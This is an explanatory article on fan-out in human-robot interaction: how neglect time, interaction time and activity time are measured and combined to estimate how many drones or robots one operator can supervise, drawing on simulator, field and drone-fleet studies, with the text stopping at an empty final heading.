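# Fan-Out and Neglect Tolerance: Estimating How Many Drones One Operator Can Supervise

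## What fan-out measures and what an estimate needs

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed the measure in the early 2000s, and drone interface designers still use it. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, names fan-out as the metric researchers use to estimate the maximum number of drones one person can control.

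How many drones one trained operator can supervise at once depends largely on how long a drone can work without attention and how long the operator needs to deal with it when it does need attention. Neither duration is a fixed property of the aircraft. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the limit varies so widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal number is impractical to define.

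Much of the interest in how many vehicles one operator can supervise is economic. A remotely controlled vehicle is expensive to build, and if each one needs its own operator, the owner gains little over an ordinary vehicle with a driver. Nickerson and Skiena (2005) made this argument about cars and rescue robots in *Attention and Communication*. They observed that people discussing such systems often mentioned a ratio of about four vehicles to one operator, but that nobody really knew whether it was possible.

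In practice, the number of robots per operator has been both far below and far above four. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, noted that most operational teams at the time needed several people for a single robot. *GURU* (2026) reports that more recent field studies in OFFSET, a swarm programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, showed that one person could supervise 100 robots of different types, although the operator's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Whether that counts as a fan-out of 100 depends on what "effectively" means, which an analyst has to decide before measuring anything.

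### Steering and supervising

Teleoperation means steering a robot directly and continuously, using a joystick or similar device. In supervisory control, a computer does the continuous steering, while the operator plans the task, gives an instruction, monitors the result, and steps in when something goes wrong or the robot needs a new instruction.

An early experiment at Brigham Young shows how much this changes. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, had 32 students guide simulated robots through cluttered worlds under three kinds of control. With a joystick, performance fell to zero after about half a second of neglect, because the robot stopped when the student let go of the stick to use the mouse. In the point-to-point mode, the student clicked on the video to tell the robot which way to turn at the next junction. In the scripted mode, the student placed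 waypoints on a map, and the robot could drive a whole route without further input if the waypoints were good. Performance declined only gradually under neglect in these two modes, which left the student time for other tasks.

While one robot runs unattended, the operator can attend to another. Crandall and Cummings describe supervisory control as two loops. In the first, the robot senses the world and acts on it. In the second, the robot sends information to the operator, who sends instructions back. Every fan-out model starts from the constraint that an operator with several robots can close the second loop for only one of them at a time, neglecting the rest meanwhile.

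In an example from Nickerson and Skiena, three semi-autonomous cars follow the same route through a city, and each needs a human at the controls to get through a traffic circle. The operator can take full control of only one car at a time. If the cars cannot stop and wait, they must set out at intervals that never put two of them in traffic circles at once. Even an operator with plenty of free time on average may face two cars that need steering in the same ten seconds.

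### The two times and the threshold

The Brigham Young group treated autonomy as a way to extend human attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich called fully independent robots an interesting but "ultimately marginal goal". People want machines that do what they ask, and the useful question is how much more one person can get done with them, which is what fan-out measures.

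Neglect time (NT) is the expected time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich pictured performance as a curve that starts high when the operator turns away and then declines. The analyst chooses the lowest acceptable performance, called the performance threshold, and draws it as a horizontal line across the curve. Neglect time ends where the two meet.

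The neglect time therefore depends on the threshold chosen. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reports a later simulator study with 40 students, in which a robot was scored by how fast it approached its goal, relative to the fastest possible rate. After 30 seconds of neglect, a scripted robot still performed at about 40 percent of capacity, while robots under the other two kinds of control were at or near zero. An analyst who accepts 40 percent can assign the scripted robot a neglect time of roughly 30 seconds, but a higher threshold would shorten it.

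Neglect time also depends on what the threshold applies to. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but makes it worse at any task that rewards speed. More obstacles shorten the same robot's neglect time. A neglect time is therefore of little use without a description of the task and surroundings.

Interaction time (IT) is the expected time a person needs to bring a robot back to acceptable performance, including working out what is wrong. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into four parts: choosing which robot to help, taking in its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan through the controls. Most of this happens in the operator's head. Crandall and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the interaction lasts until the robot reaches *peak* performance. Times measured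 that way can be longer, so anyone using a published figure should check which definition it is based on.

Activity time (AT) is the time a robot stays effective after a command, whether or not the operator is watching it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), introduced it because watching and neglecting are hard to tell apart from outside. An operator who distrusts a robot's distance sensor may follow it all the way to the end of a leg. The robot is active throughout, but the operator has not neglected it and has gained no time for other robots. Olsen and Wood relate the three times as follows:

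AT = O × IT + NT

Here O is the overlap, the fraction of the interaction during which the robot is also working.

They compare driving a car with setting up a factory robot. A car moves nearly all the time the driver is steering it, so O is close to 1, and the driver can safely ignore it for hardly any time, so NT is close to zero. Activity time is then about equal to interaction time, so nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up, so O is 0, but after a day of setup it may run for days or months, so one engineer can look after many robots.

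Drones fall in between. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator needs 30 seconds to redirect a drone, that the drone keeps searching for half of that time, and that it then works alone for five minutes. Its neglect time is 300 seconds and its activity time is 0.5 × 30 + 300, or 315 seconds. The difference is small here, but it grows when operators spend a long time watching drones that are already working.

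Olsen and Goodrich used "neglect tolerance" for what is defined above as neglect time. Crandall and colleagues used it for the pair (NT, IT), reasoning that both values determine how well a robot fits into an operator's workload. From here on, neglect tolerance means the pair of neglect time and interaction time that keeps a robot at a chosen level of performance.

### What the basic model assumes

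The simplest fan-out models, which compare the time a robot can run with the time it takes up, rest on four assumptions.

- The robots are identical. One pair of times then describes every robot in the team. A mixed team needs a pair for each type.
- The tasks are independent. Crandall and colleagues spell this out: no robot can do another's job, and the performance of one does not depend on the performance of another.
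- There is one operator, who handles one problem at a time. While that person helps one robot, the others get nothing.
- Conditions are steady. The difficulty of the task and the number of robots stay the same, so that one cycle of neglect and service resembles the next.

The assumption of steady conditions applies to the number of drones as well as to terrain and weather. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people short clips of simulated drone swarms and asked them to report the colour of a drone that vanished. When the swarm had just shrunk slightly, participants tended to report a workload equal to or higher than when its size had not changed. The effect was modest and the task was artificial, but the result suggests that the workload from a given number of drones depends partly on how many there were a moment earlier. All four assumptions are harder to meet in combat.

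An estimate needs a defined task, a measure of performance, a threshold on that measure, and values for neglect time and interaction time. Both times should come from operators with the same skills as the people who will do the job, using the same interface. Crandall and colleagues attach the condition about skills to their own figures. Even then, neglect time depends on both what the robot can do and what the operator believes it can do. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separated these components and found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out.

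### Onboard detection and on-the-loop supervision

The early experiments used robots that had to find their way through mazes, but for many drones today the more demanding job is finding things on the ground. Onboard detection is software on the drone that finds possible targets in its own sensor data, without a person watching live video. Typically the software scores what the camera sees and, when a score passes a set threshold, sends an alert prompting the operator to check a possible target. *Attune* (2026), which studies the attention of remote robot operators, distinguishes continuous monitoring from managing by exception, where the operator responds to alerts. Onboard detection can greatly lengthen neglect time, because the search continues while the operator is looking elsewhere. It also gives the operator less control over when interactions happen, since alerts arrive whenever the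 software detects a possible target, and several drones may send them at once. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alerts, which take time to dismiss.

Under on-the-loop supervision, the machine acts unless the operator intervenes. The operator usually has a veto window, a limited time to stop an action the machine has announced. The alternative, often called in-the-loop control, makes the machine wait for approval. When the operator is busy, a drone that needs approval waits and the team loses time, whereas a drone supervised on the loop goes ahead unchecked. A fan-out study that counts how many drones are working would therefore treat the waiting drone as a loss and the unchecked one as a success.

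### Uses of the number

The most direct use is staffing. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn physical tasks partly from human help, records how long one robot ran and how long a person spent intervening in each of four tasks. In one task, the person intervened for 21 seconds of a 2,472-second run. These figures imply that an operator shared by ten robots would have a utilisation, or share of time spent busy, of between 8.5 and 30.8 percent, depending on the task. *Reverse to Advance* did not test ten robots together, and it notes that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

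Designers use fan-out to compare interfaces, as Olsen and Wood intended. When they cut the screen resolution so that users had to scroll around the maze, the computed effort per interaction rose by 25 to 46 percent, depending on the type of robot. Such a comparison can be informative even if the absolute fan-out is wrong, since the same errors affect both interfaces.

Fan-out is also cited in claims about human oversight, where it matters more than in a design study. Saying that one person supervises twenty drones implies that the person could notice a mistake and stop it. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) warns that as one operator oversees more robots, workload rises and situational awareness declines, which can lead to missed interventions and a loss of meaningful human control. A fan-out of twenty on a search task, where the threshold is based on ground covered per hour, does not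 show whether the operator can catch a wrongly identified target.

The *Teams* section of Goodrich and Schultz's survey *Human–Robot Interaction* (2007) presents fan-out as an upper bound for independent, identical robots. It calls the measure, as then formulated, "only a designer guideline", not precise enough, for example, to determine when an adaptive system should take over work from a busy operator. That judgement still seems right for the basic model. A rough bound can rule out an unworkable ratio of drones to operators or show which of two designs deserves a trial, but a commander setting crew sizes needs to know what happens at bad moments as well as on average.

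The survey also reports doubts about asking how many robots one operator can supervise. Flying an uncrewed aircraft typically took at least two people, a pilot and someone to manage the cameras and other sensors, and field trials in search and rescue also supported a minimum of two operators. Some researchers considered the one-operator question ill-formed when robots mainly gather information. Others preferred to ask how many people it takes to manage a fixed number of robots efficiently, with operators handing robots over to one another as the work shifts. A unit with twelve drones and three trained people may learn more from that question than from asking how many drones one person could handle alone.

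## Measuring neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time and interaction time are both hard to observe in ordinary use. Olsen and Goodrich proposed two ways to measure neglect time. In the first, an experimenter puts the robot in a random place, gives it a random goal, and times how long it keeps making acceptable progress alone. The result depends only on the robot and its surroundings. In the second, the experimenter watches people at work and records the time from one instruction to the next, or until performance falls below the threshold if that happens sooner. This is closer to real use, but the result also reflects the operators' habits, such as intervening before a robot needs help. Interaction time is even harder to measure, because an operator looking at a screen may be planning a route or daydreaming.

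Crandall and colleagues (2005) avoided both problems by controlling when the operator looked away. Their method uses measurements from individual robots, so the analyst does not have to test teams of every size.

### Forcing the operator to look away

The method relies on a secondary task, which is other work that takes the operator's attention off the robot. In the simulator study it went as follows:

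1. The operator works with a robot for as long as they like, then clicks a button to show they have finished.
2. The software removes the robot's controls from the screen and picks a neglect time at random from a preset list. The operator cannot help the robot again until that time is up.
3. Meanwhile, the operator guides a second robot. If both robots are off limits, the operator solves two-digit addition and subtraction problems.
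4. When the neglect time is up and the operator has finished with the other robot, the first robot's controls return and the operator gets it moving properly again.
5. The computer records the robot's performance throughout, along with the time since the operator left or came back.

The method needs a measure of performance that works from moment to moment, because a completion time says nothing about how the robot was doing halfway through. For a robot driving through a maze to a goal, Crandall and colleagues compared its actual progress with the most it could have made:

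performance = (distance to goal before − distance to goal after) / (top speed × time elapsed)

The simulated robots had a top speed of 30 inches per second. A robot that got 15 inches closer to its goal in one second therefore scored 0.5. A stationary robot scored zero, and one moving away from its goal had a negative score.

The software measured distance along the shortest route through the maze. Olsen and Goodrich had pointed out that a robot can approach its target quickly while driving into a dead end, and this measure avoids that problem. However, the calculation requires a complete map and a known goal. Someone measuring a search drone has neither, and might have to use something like the area of new ground searched per minute.

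Averaging the scores over many sessions gives two curves. The neglect curve shows expected performance against the time since the operator turned away. A single robot may behave quite differently. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. On each leg, its performance is constant and then drops abruptly to zero. The curve declines smoothly only because it averages many legs with obstacles at different distances. An expected performance of 0.4 could therefore mean that every robot is working at 40 percent of capacity, or that 40 percent of them are working perfectly and the rest have stopped.

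The interface efficiency curve shows expected performance against the time since the operator turned back to the robot. It typically stays low for a few seconds while the operator works out what is going on, then climbs. Its shape can depend on how long the operator was away, so the experimenter needs a separate curve for each length of neglect. Both curves also depend on how difficult the surroundings are. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey that applies the same two measures to swarms, adds that a highly autonomous robot loses little from neglect but also gains less from human attention.

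### Turning the curves into two times

The analyst now chooses a performance threshold. Suppose a search drone's performance is 0.8 when the operator turns away and falls by 0.1 for every minute of neglect. If the threshold is 0.5, the neglect curve reaches it after three minutes. The operator has to return slightly earlier, because performance keeps falling while they take in the drone's situation. If that takes ten seconds, the usable neglect time is 170 seconds. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the usable neglect time to 50 seconds.

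Crandall and colleagues measured interaction time as the average time operators spent on a robot after neglecting it for that long. This is a practical substitute for their formal definition, since operators sometimes stop before the robot reaches peak performance or continue after it does.

Suppose the operator in the example spends 30 seconds on the drone after the longer absence and 20 seconds after the shorter one. With the lower threshold, the drone takes up 30 of every 200 seconds, or 15 percent of the operator's time. With the higher threshold it takes up 20 of every 70 seconds, or 29 percent. Olsen and Goodrich call this share robot attention demand:

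robot attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

The stricter threshold nearly doubles the demand, even though each interaction is shorter. It also raises the drone's average performance, because the drone spends less time in the lower part of the curve.

Extra attention does not always improve performance, though. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003), a master's thesis that gives the simulator study's results in more detail, plots average performance against attention demand. For robots under point-to-point control in a fairly simple maze, performance peaked when the operator spent about half their time on the robot, and fell if they spent more. Cutting the share to 30 percent reduced performance only slightly, so aiming for the peak would use a lot of operator time for a small gain.

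Where nobody can record individual interactions, Olsen and Goodrich suggest working backwards from the operator's free time, FT, the fraction of the task during which the robot needs no attention:

IT = NT × (1 − FT) / FT

If a drone has a neglect time of 60 seconds and its operator is free 80 percent of the time, the interaction time is 60 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 15 seconds. Experimenters can't observe free time directly either, so they usually infer it from how much of a secondary task people complete. This is good enough to compare two interfaces but gives only a rough value in seconds.

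### Results from the simulator

The 40 participants were undergraduates in computer science and engineering who had never driven the robots. Each did three ten-minute sessions, 120 in total, and used two of the three control schemes. The schemes were again joystick, point-to-point and scripted control, and in all three the robot tried to avoid obstacles by itself. The results below are for mazes of moderate difficulty, scoring 0.35 on a complexity scale from 0 to 1.

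| Control scheme | Sessions | Neglect times tested | Performance after 30 seconds of neglect | Recovery when the operator returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 15 | Brief interruptions only | Zero | Fastest |
| Point-to-point | 48 | 5 to 30 seconds | At or near zero | Slower, to about the same peak as the joystick |
| Scripted waypoints | 57 | 10 to 60 seconds | About 40 percent of capacity | Slower, to a lower peak |

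The lower peak for scripted robots is misleading. According to Crandall, their performance kept rising for a few seconds after the operator left, because a robot with new waypoints first had to turn in place to face the right way. Judging by the interface efficiency curve alone would underrate the scheme that left the operator the most free time.

More complex mazes shortened neglect times sharply. At a complexity of 0.2, the expected performance of a point-to-point robot fell from 0.6 to 0.15 over 30 seconds of neglect. At a complexity of 0.6, it started at about 0.42 and was close to zero after about 12 seconds. With a performance threshold of 0.15, the same robot under the same controls would have a neglect time of about 30 seconds in the first maze and less than 12 in the second, before allowing for the time the operator needs to catch up. When Crandall set the threshold at half of peak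 performance or higher, point-to-point robots could not be left alone at all in some of the most complex conditions.

Interaction time sometimes depended on neglect time. Operators spent about as long on a scripted robot after 40 seconds away as after 20 seconds, but considerably longer after 60 seconds in all but the simplest conditions. According to Crandall, the shorter absences often ended in a quick check that the robot was still following its route, whereas after a minute the robot was more likely to have reached its goal and to need a new route. Pairing an interaction time measured after short absences with a much longer neglect time would therefore be a mistake.

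### A real robot in a condemned building

Crandall and colleagues repeated the exercise with a wheeled Pioneer robot in a condemned building, where they used boxes to create clutter and something like a maze. The participants were eight college students who had driven the robot before with a similar interface. Their secondary task was Tetris. The study compared only point-to-point and scripted control, in a simple layout and a more complex one.

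In the simulator, scripted control was better than point-to-point control in almost every respect. In the building, point-to-point control reached higher performance than scripted control, but its performance still declined much faster under neglect. The better choice there depended on whether the operator needed high performance from the robot or more time for other work.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the change largely to localisation, the robot's estimate of its own position. A robot can use a waypoint on the operator's map only if it can work out where that point is relative to itself. The real robot estimated its position imprecisely, so it sometimes headed for the wrong place. An instruction such as "turn left at the next junction" depends much less on the map. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in the operators' experience and in the secondary task,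 so they do not isolate the effect of localisation. For drones that fly between waypoints, this possible effect is a good reason to measure neglect time with the positioning errors expected in service.

### Predicting the performance of three robots

Measurements from individual robots can help with staffing only if they predict what happens when one person runs several robots at once. Crandall and colleagues tested this with two groups of people in simulated mazes, using point-to-point control and a more autonomous scheme called region of interest. In the second scheme, the operator dropped a marker on the map and the robot planned its own route there, exploring where necessary.

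Thirteen people provided the neglect and interface efficiency curves. The researchers then predicted the performance of every possible team of three: all point-to-point, all region-of-interest, and the two mixtures. For each team, they looked for the thresholds that gave the best total performance while keeping the sum of the three attention demands to at most 100 percent of the operator's time. They converted the result into a completion time using the average distance a robot must travel.

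A second group of 24 people then ran the three-robot teams. An earlier account of the experiment, *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003), gives the number as 23. The map always had three goals, and a new one appeared whenever a robot reached one. The session ended when the team had collected nine.

The predictions were close to the actual times in the simpler mazes, but in complex mazes, teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted. The workload was extremely high, and people had found a way to reduce it. They stationed the robots in different parts of the maze, which the paper calls a "zone defense", and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. They ignored any robot that had no goals in its area.

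This strategy worked because any robot could collect any goal, so the tasks were not independent. In the model, a neglected robot counted as a loss, but a robot parked in a useful place could help the team without the operator's attention. The prediction would have failed even with perfect measurements of neglect time and interaction time.

The model still ranked the teams in almost the right order. In the cases where its times were wrong, it predicted that two robots would do as well as three. This was a sign that the operator was overloaded, and so a warning that the times might be unreliable. With only 9 to 15 runs for each combination of team and maze, the evidence is better for the ranking than for any particular completion time.

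### Choices that change the result

A threshold on average performance can hide a wide spread. Under one set of conditions in the simulator study, a joystick robot performed at 0.2 or better only about 70 percent of the time after about ten seconds of attention, even though its average performance was far higher than 0.2. Crandall and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead require, for example, 90 percent confidence that the robot will not fail. This suits work where a single failure has serious consequences, and it will often give a shorter neglect time than a threshold on the average would.

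An operator's experience affects how much an intervention helps, as well as how long it takes. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered. Robots helped by intermediate or experienced users covered significantly more ground than robots left alone, but robots helped by novices did not. Novices also intervened significantly earlier than the other groups.

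The study included only five experienced users, and a single intervention per tunnel shows little about sustained supervision. Even so, the results suggest that figures obtained from a system's developers may be too optimistic for newly trained operators. Operators' own assessments of how well they are doing are not a reliable check. Among those who answered, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experienced users' 6.8.

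Neglect time depends on the environment, so an average over easy and difficult terrain may be wrong for both. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the density of obstacles is what matters, so a larger area with the same density should leave the neglect curve unchanged. A drone's neglect time over farmland may therefore hold for a larger stretch of farmland but not for a town.

Difficulty is itself hard to measure. Crandall and Goodrich note in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* that the same world can be simple for one robot and complex for another. Their scale combined the number of junctions with the amount of clutter. In the middle of the scale, performance during interactions hardly fell as the score rose, and sometimes improved slightly. When Crandall used clutter alone, performance declined more clearly, as expected. Recording conditions such as junctions and clutter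 separately is safer than relying on a single score.

In the secondary-task method, the computer decides which robot the operator sees next, so the measured interaction time leaves out the time spent choosing which robot to help. An operator with a dozen drones may have to make that choice constantly. The standard model also assumes that robots never ask for help unnecessarily. *Experimenting Extended Neglect Tolerance Model for Human Robot Interactions in Service Missions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) added the demands of false alarms to the model and tested it on a service robot that helped people walk. The extended model gave better estimates of both performance and attention demand.

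**Simulator or field.** Crandall checked the simulator by running the same small experiment in both settings. Four people drove a real robot around a university building while doing arithmetic, and seven others drove a simulated robot through a similar layout. With an ordinary joystick, people spent 38 percent of their time on the arithmetic when the robot was real and 64 percent when it was simulated. When the robot helped to avoid obstacles, the figures were 57 and 72 percent. The assisted version did better in both settings, but each version looked less demanding than it was in the simulator, which had no sensor noise and shorter communication delays. Crandall concluded that the simulator was suitable for showing trends, but that its values should not be used in the real world.

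Because field trials are expensive, Crandall also tried to reproduce the curves with only three participants per control scheme and heavier smoothing of the data. The resulting curves were usually within 0.2 of those from the full study and led to the same broad ranking. An error of 0.2 is still large for an absolute estimate. The point-to-point robot in the simpler maze lost 0.45 over 30 seconds, so if the decline were steady, that error would shift its neglect time by about 13 seconds. A small trial can help to choose between two interfaces, but a neglect time estimated from it needs a wide margin of error.

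## Calculating the ceiling on the number of robots

Researchers use two formulas to turn these times into a fan-out (FO):

FO = NT / IT + 1

FO = AT / IT

Both give a ceiling on fan-out because they assume that no robot ever waits for the operator. Real vehicles do wait, which lowers the number. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes the neglect-time formula as one of the few attempts to predict such a limit from theory.

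### Counting the robots an operator can serve

Crandall and colleagues derive the neglect-time formula, NT / IT + 1, by counting how many interactions fit into a single neglect time. After dealing with one robot, the operator can deal with others until the first robot's neglect time (NT) runs out. Each of the others takes one interaction time (IT), so NT / IT is the number of other robots, and the 1 is the robot the operator started with.

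Suppose each drone has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds. The ceiling is 60 / 10 + 1, or 7 drones. The operator spends the first 10 seconds on drone 1 and the next 60 seconds on drones 2 to 7, then returns to drone 1 just as its neglect time ends. This leaves the operator no free time. With an eighth drone, the operator would be away from each drone for 70 seconds, so every drone would spend 10 seconds of each round below the performance threshold.

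Fractions need rounding down. With a neglect time of 65 seconds the formula gives 7.5, but the operator can still serve only seven drones.

Olsen and Goodrich derive the same formula from robot attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. In the example, that share is 10 / (10 + 60), or one-seventh, so seven drones take up all the operator's time.

Because the formula is a ratio, either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time raises the ceiling in the example from 7 to 13. But a two-second error affects the result much more if it is in the interaction time. If the true interaction time is 8 or 12 seconds instead of 10, the result before rounding is 8.5 or 6. A two-second error in neglect time changes it by only 0.2. An analyst with limited time for measurement should usually spend more of it on interaction time.

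### Counting the robots at work

The activity-time formula comes from Olsen and Wood. Each interaction takes the operator IT seconds and yields AT seconds of robot work. Suppose the drones in the example keep searching for half of each interaction, so their activity time is 0.5 × 10 + 60, or 65 seconds. An operator who is always busy completes 360 interactions an hour, which yield 23,400 seconds of drone work. Dividing that by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives an average of 6.5 drones at work, the same as 65 / 10.

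Substituting AT = O × IT + NT shows how the two formulas are related:

AT / IT = NT / IT + O

The two formulas give the same ceiling when O is 1, meaning a robot works throughout the interaction, and differ by one robot when O is 0, meaning it stops for the whole interaction.

| Overlap (O) | Activity time | Drones at work (AT / IT) | Drones served (NT / IT + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 seconds | 7 | 7 |
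| 0.5 | 65 seconds | 6.5 | 7 |
| 0 | 60 seconds | 6 | 7 |

In all three cases, six drones are working alone while the operator deals with the seventh. The results differ only because of whether the seventh is also working. The number of drones served is the figure needed to decide how many to assign to each operator, but estimating how much ground the team will cover requires the number at work. The difference matters more in small teams. If the ceiling is two drones and each stops working while the operator deals with it, only one is working at any moment.

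Olsen and Wood switched to activity time after finding that neglect times measured with random starting points and goals were consistently too long to match actual use. This was partly because people gave the robots shorter goals than the robots could have handled.

*FleetScape* applies the activity-time formula to drones inspecting buildings. In pilot studies, its designers timed three kinds of interaction: about 5 seconds to launch a recharged drone, 51 seconds to plan a new route and 38 seconds to take manual control after a GPS failure or collision warning. They estimated that each drone would need a launch every 526 seconds and each of the other two interactions 0.4 times in a seven-minute session. At these rates, each drone needs attention about every 263 seconds.

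The average interaction time has to reflect how often each kind of interaction occurs. Launches are short but make up half of all interactions, so the weighted average is 24.81 seconds. The ceiling is therefore 263 / 24.81, or about 10.6 drones. A simple average of the three durations would be about 31 seconds, giving a ceiling of only 8.4.

The 263 seconds between requests already include the time the operator spends on the drone. Treating them as neglect time and adding one to the ratio would count that time twice. *FleetScape* describes 10.6 drones as an upper bound under reliable autonomy. Communication delays and positioning errors in real flights would probably make interactions longer and more frequent.

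### Testing a mixed team

If the robots differ, no single pair of neglect and interaction times describes the team, but the analyst can test whether one operator could supervise a proposed team. Put simply, Crandall and colleagues' test requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others.

Consider three drones with different jobs:

| Drone | Neglect time | Interaction time | Time needed for the other two | Result |
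|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, searching streets | 40 seconds | 15 seconds | 50 seconds | Fails |
| B, searching farmland | 180 seconds | 20 seconds | 45 seconds | Passes |
| C, following a road | 120 seconds | 30 seconds | 35 seconds | Passes |

If the operator takes the drones in turn without a break, drone A spends 10 seconds of every round below its performance threshold. The team therefore fails, even though B and C have plenty of time to spare.

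In their predictions for three-robot teams, Crandall and colleagues instead required the attention demands to total no more than 100 percent. Here they total only about 57 percent (27 for A, 10 for B and 20 for C). For identical robots, the two tests always agree. In a mixed team, the total shows whether the operator has enough time overall, but the neglect-time test also shows whether a simple rotation will bring the operator back to each robot soon enough.

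One operator can sometimes still supervise a team that fails the neglect-time test by visiting the drones in a different order. In the order A, B, A, C, drone A is alone for only 20 or 30 seconds at a time, and B and C are still well within their limits. But if drone C needed 45 seconds of uninterrupted attention, no order would work, because A's neglect time would run out during a single interaction with C. The unit would then have to give A more autonomy, shorten the interaction with C or assign one of the drones to someone else.

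People may also stop taking the robots in turn, as they did with the "zone defense" in the three-robot experiment. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, attribute that change to the short neglect times of the less autonomous robots in the most complex mazes, which left the operator too little time to serve them all. A failed test therefore shows only that the operator can't serve every robot in turn, and the team may still manage the job if the robots can share the work. Group commands can also avoid the limit, and Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, notes that the older fan-out models cover only interactions with one robot at a time.

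### Measuring fan-out directly

An experimenter can also measure fan-out directly. One way is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving. The fan-out is the number of robots at which this plateau begins. This method measures how much extra robots help with the actual job, but it takes a lot of time and many participants. If the plateau could lie anywhere between 4 and 12 robots, the experimenter has to test many team sizes, each with enough people and tasks to average out the differences between them. Olsen and Wood point out that a single run of a realistic task can take from 20 minutes to several hours.

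The easier method is to give people more robots than they can use, count the active ones at regular intervals and take the average. Olsen and Goodrich count a robot as active if it is performing above the threshold. The surplus robots add some mental load, so the average is only an estimate of fan-out. The average also corresponds to AT / IT, since it leaves out any robot that stops while the operator deals with it.

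*FleetScape* shows how hard it can be to find a plateau. Six experienced pilots ran seven-minute simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The buildings had 532 inspection points in all.

| Drones | Average points covered per drone | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 |

The second group of five drones added about 184 points and the third group about 100, so the total was still rising at 15 drones, well above the calculated ceiling of 10.6. The smaller gain from the last five could mean that the pilots were overloaded, but the team was already covering about 90 percent of the points, so there may also have been too few left for the extra drones to cover. Other measures declined earlier, including the pilots' average score on questions about the drones' status, which fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and was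 0.61 with 15. These figures are rough because there were only six pilots, but looking only for a plateau in coverage would have missed the decline in what the pilots knew about their drones.

When a job cannot use any more robots, adding them does not help, even if the operator could handle them. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation and give two causes. The job may be too small for another robot to be useful, for example a third robot when there are only two targets to reach. Or the space may be too crowded for more robots to work.

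Olsen and Wood ran into both problems in their early trials. They started all the robots in one corner of a maze, where only those at the edge of the explored area could do anything useful. Users concentrated on the robots in front and left the rest behind, so the measured fan-out was low. Spreading the robots around the edges of the maze solved this, though it made the search less realistic. Showing users the whole maze also caused saturation sooner, because sending robots to known targets takes less work than exploring, so Olsen and Wood kept unexplored areas hidden in the main experiments.

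The amount of useful work changed during a run. In 18 runs by eight people using the most capable robots, the number of active robots rose as people got them moving, then fell as fewer targets remained. An average over the whole run includes both slow periods, so it can understate how many robots a person could handle at the busiest time.

### Races with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested the activity-time formula with three types of simulated robot that differed in intelligence but had identical controls. The user dragged a small square to where the robot should go. A *simple* robot drove straight towards the square and stopped at the first obstacle. A *bounce* robot deflected off obstacles as long as it could keep getting closer, but got trapped in dead ends. A *plan* robot detected all obstacles within a certain radius and worked out a route around them, so only larger dead ends trapped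 it.

Some of the paid students made little effort in the early trials, so Olsen and Wood held races in which groups of eight people competed for cash prizes. In the first competition, each person ran eight races with 18 robots and 10 targets, for a total of 64 runs. Each person used simple robots in two races, bounce robots in three and plan robots in three. The maze had an obstacle density of 35 percent in the first competition and 22 percent in the second.

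Nobody could observe interaction time directly, so Olsen and Wood divided activity time by the measured fan-out and called the result interaction effort. They reasoned that if the formula was correct, the effort should be about the same for all three robot types, because they shared controls.

| Robot | Obstacle density | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
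| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The effort did not differ significantly between the types in either competition, which supports the formula. Fan-out rose roughly in proportion to activity time. A more intelligent robot and a less cluttered maze each increased fan-out, and together they raised its mean from 1.46 to 9.09.

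Some of this agreement follows from the way Olsen and Wood measured the quantities. If every period of activity begins with a command, the total time robots spend working equals the number of commands multiplied by the average activity time. Dividing that total by the length of the race gives the average number of active robots, which is the measured fan-out. Interaction effort, calculated as activity time divided by fan-out, is therefore the average time between commands. The experimental finding is that people gave commands at about the same rate whichever type of robot they had. Because interaction effort is calculated this way, it includes any time the user spends resting or waiting with nothing useful to do, so it is a reliable guide to an interface only when users are working hard.

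### Where the equation broke down

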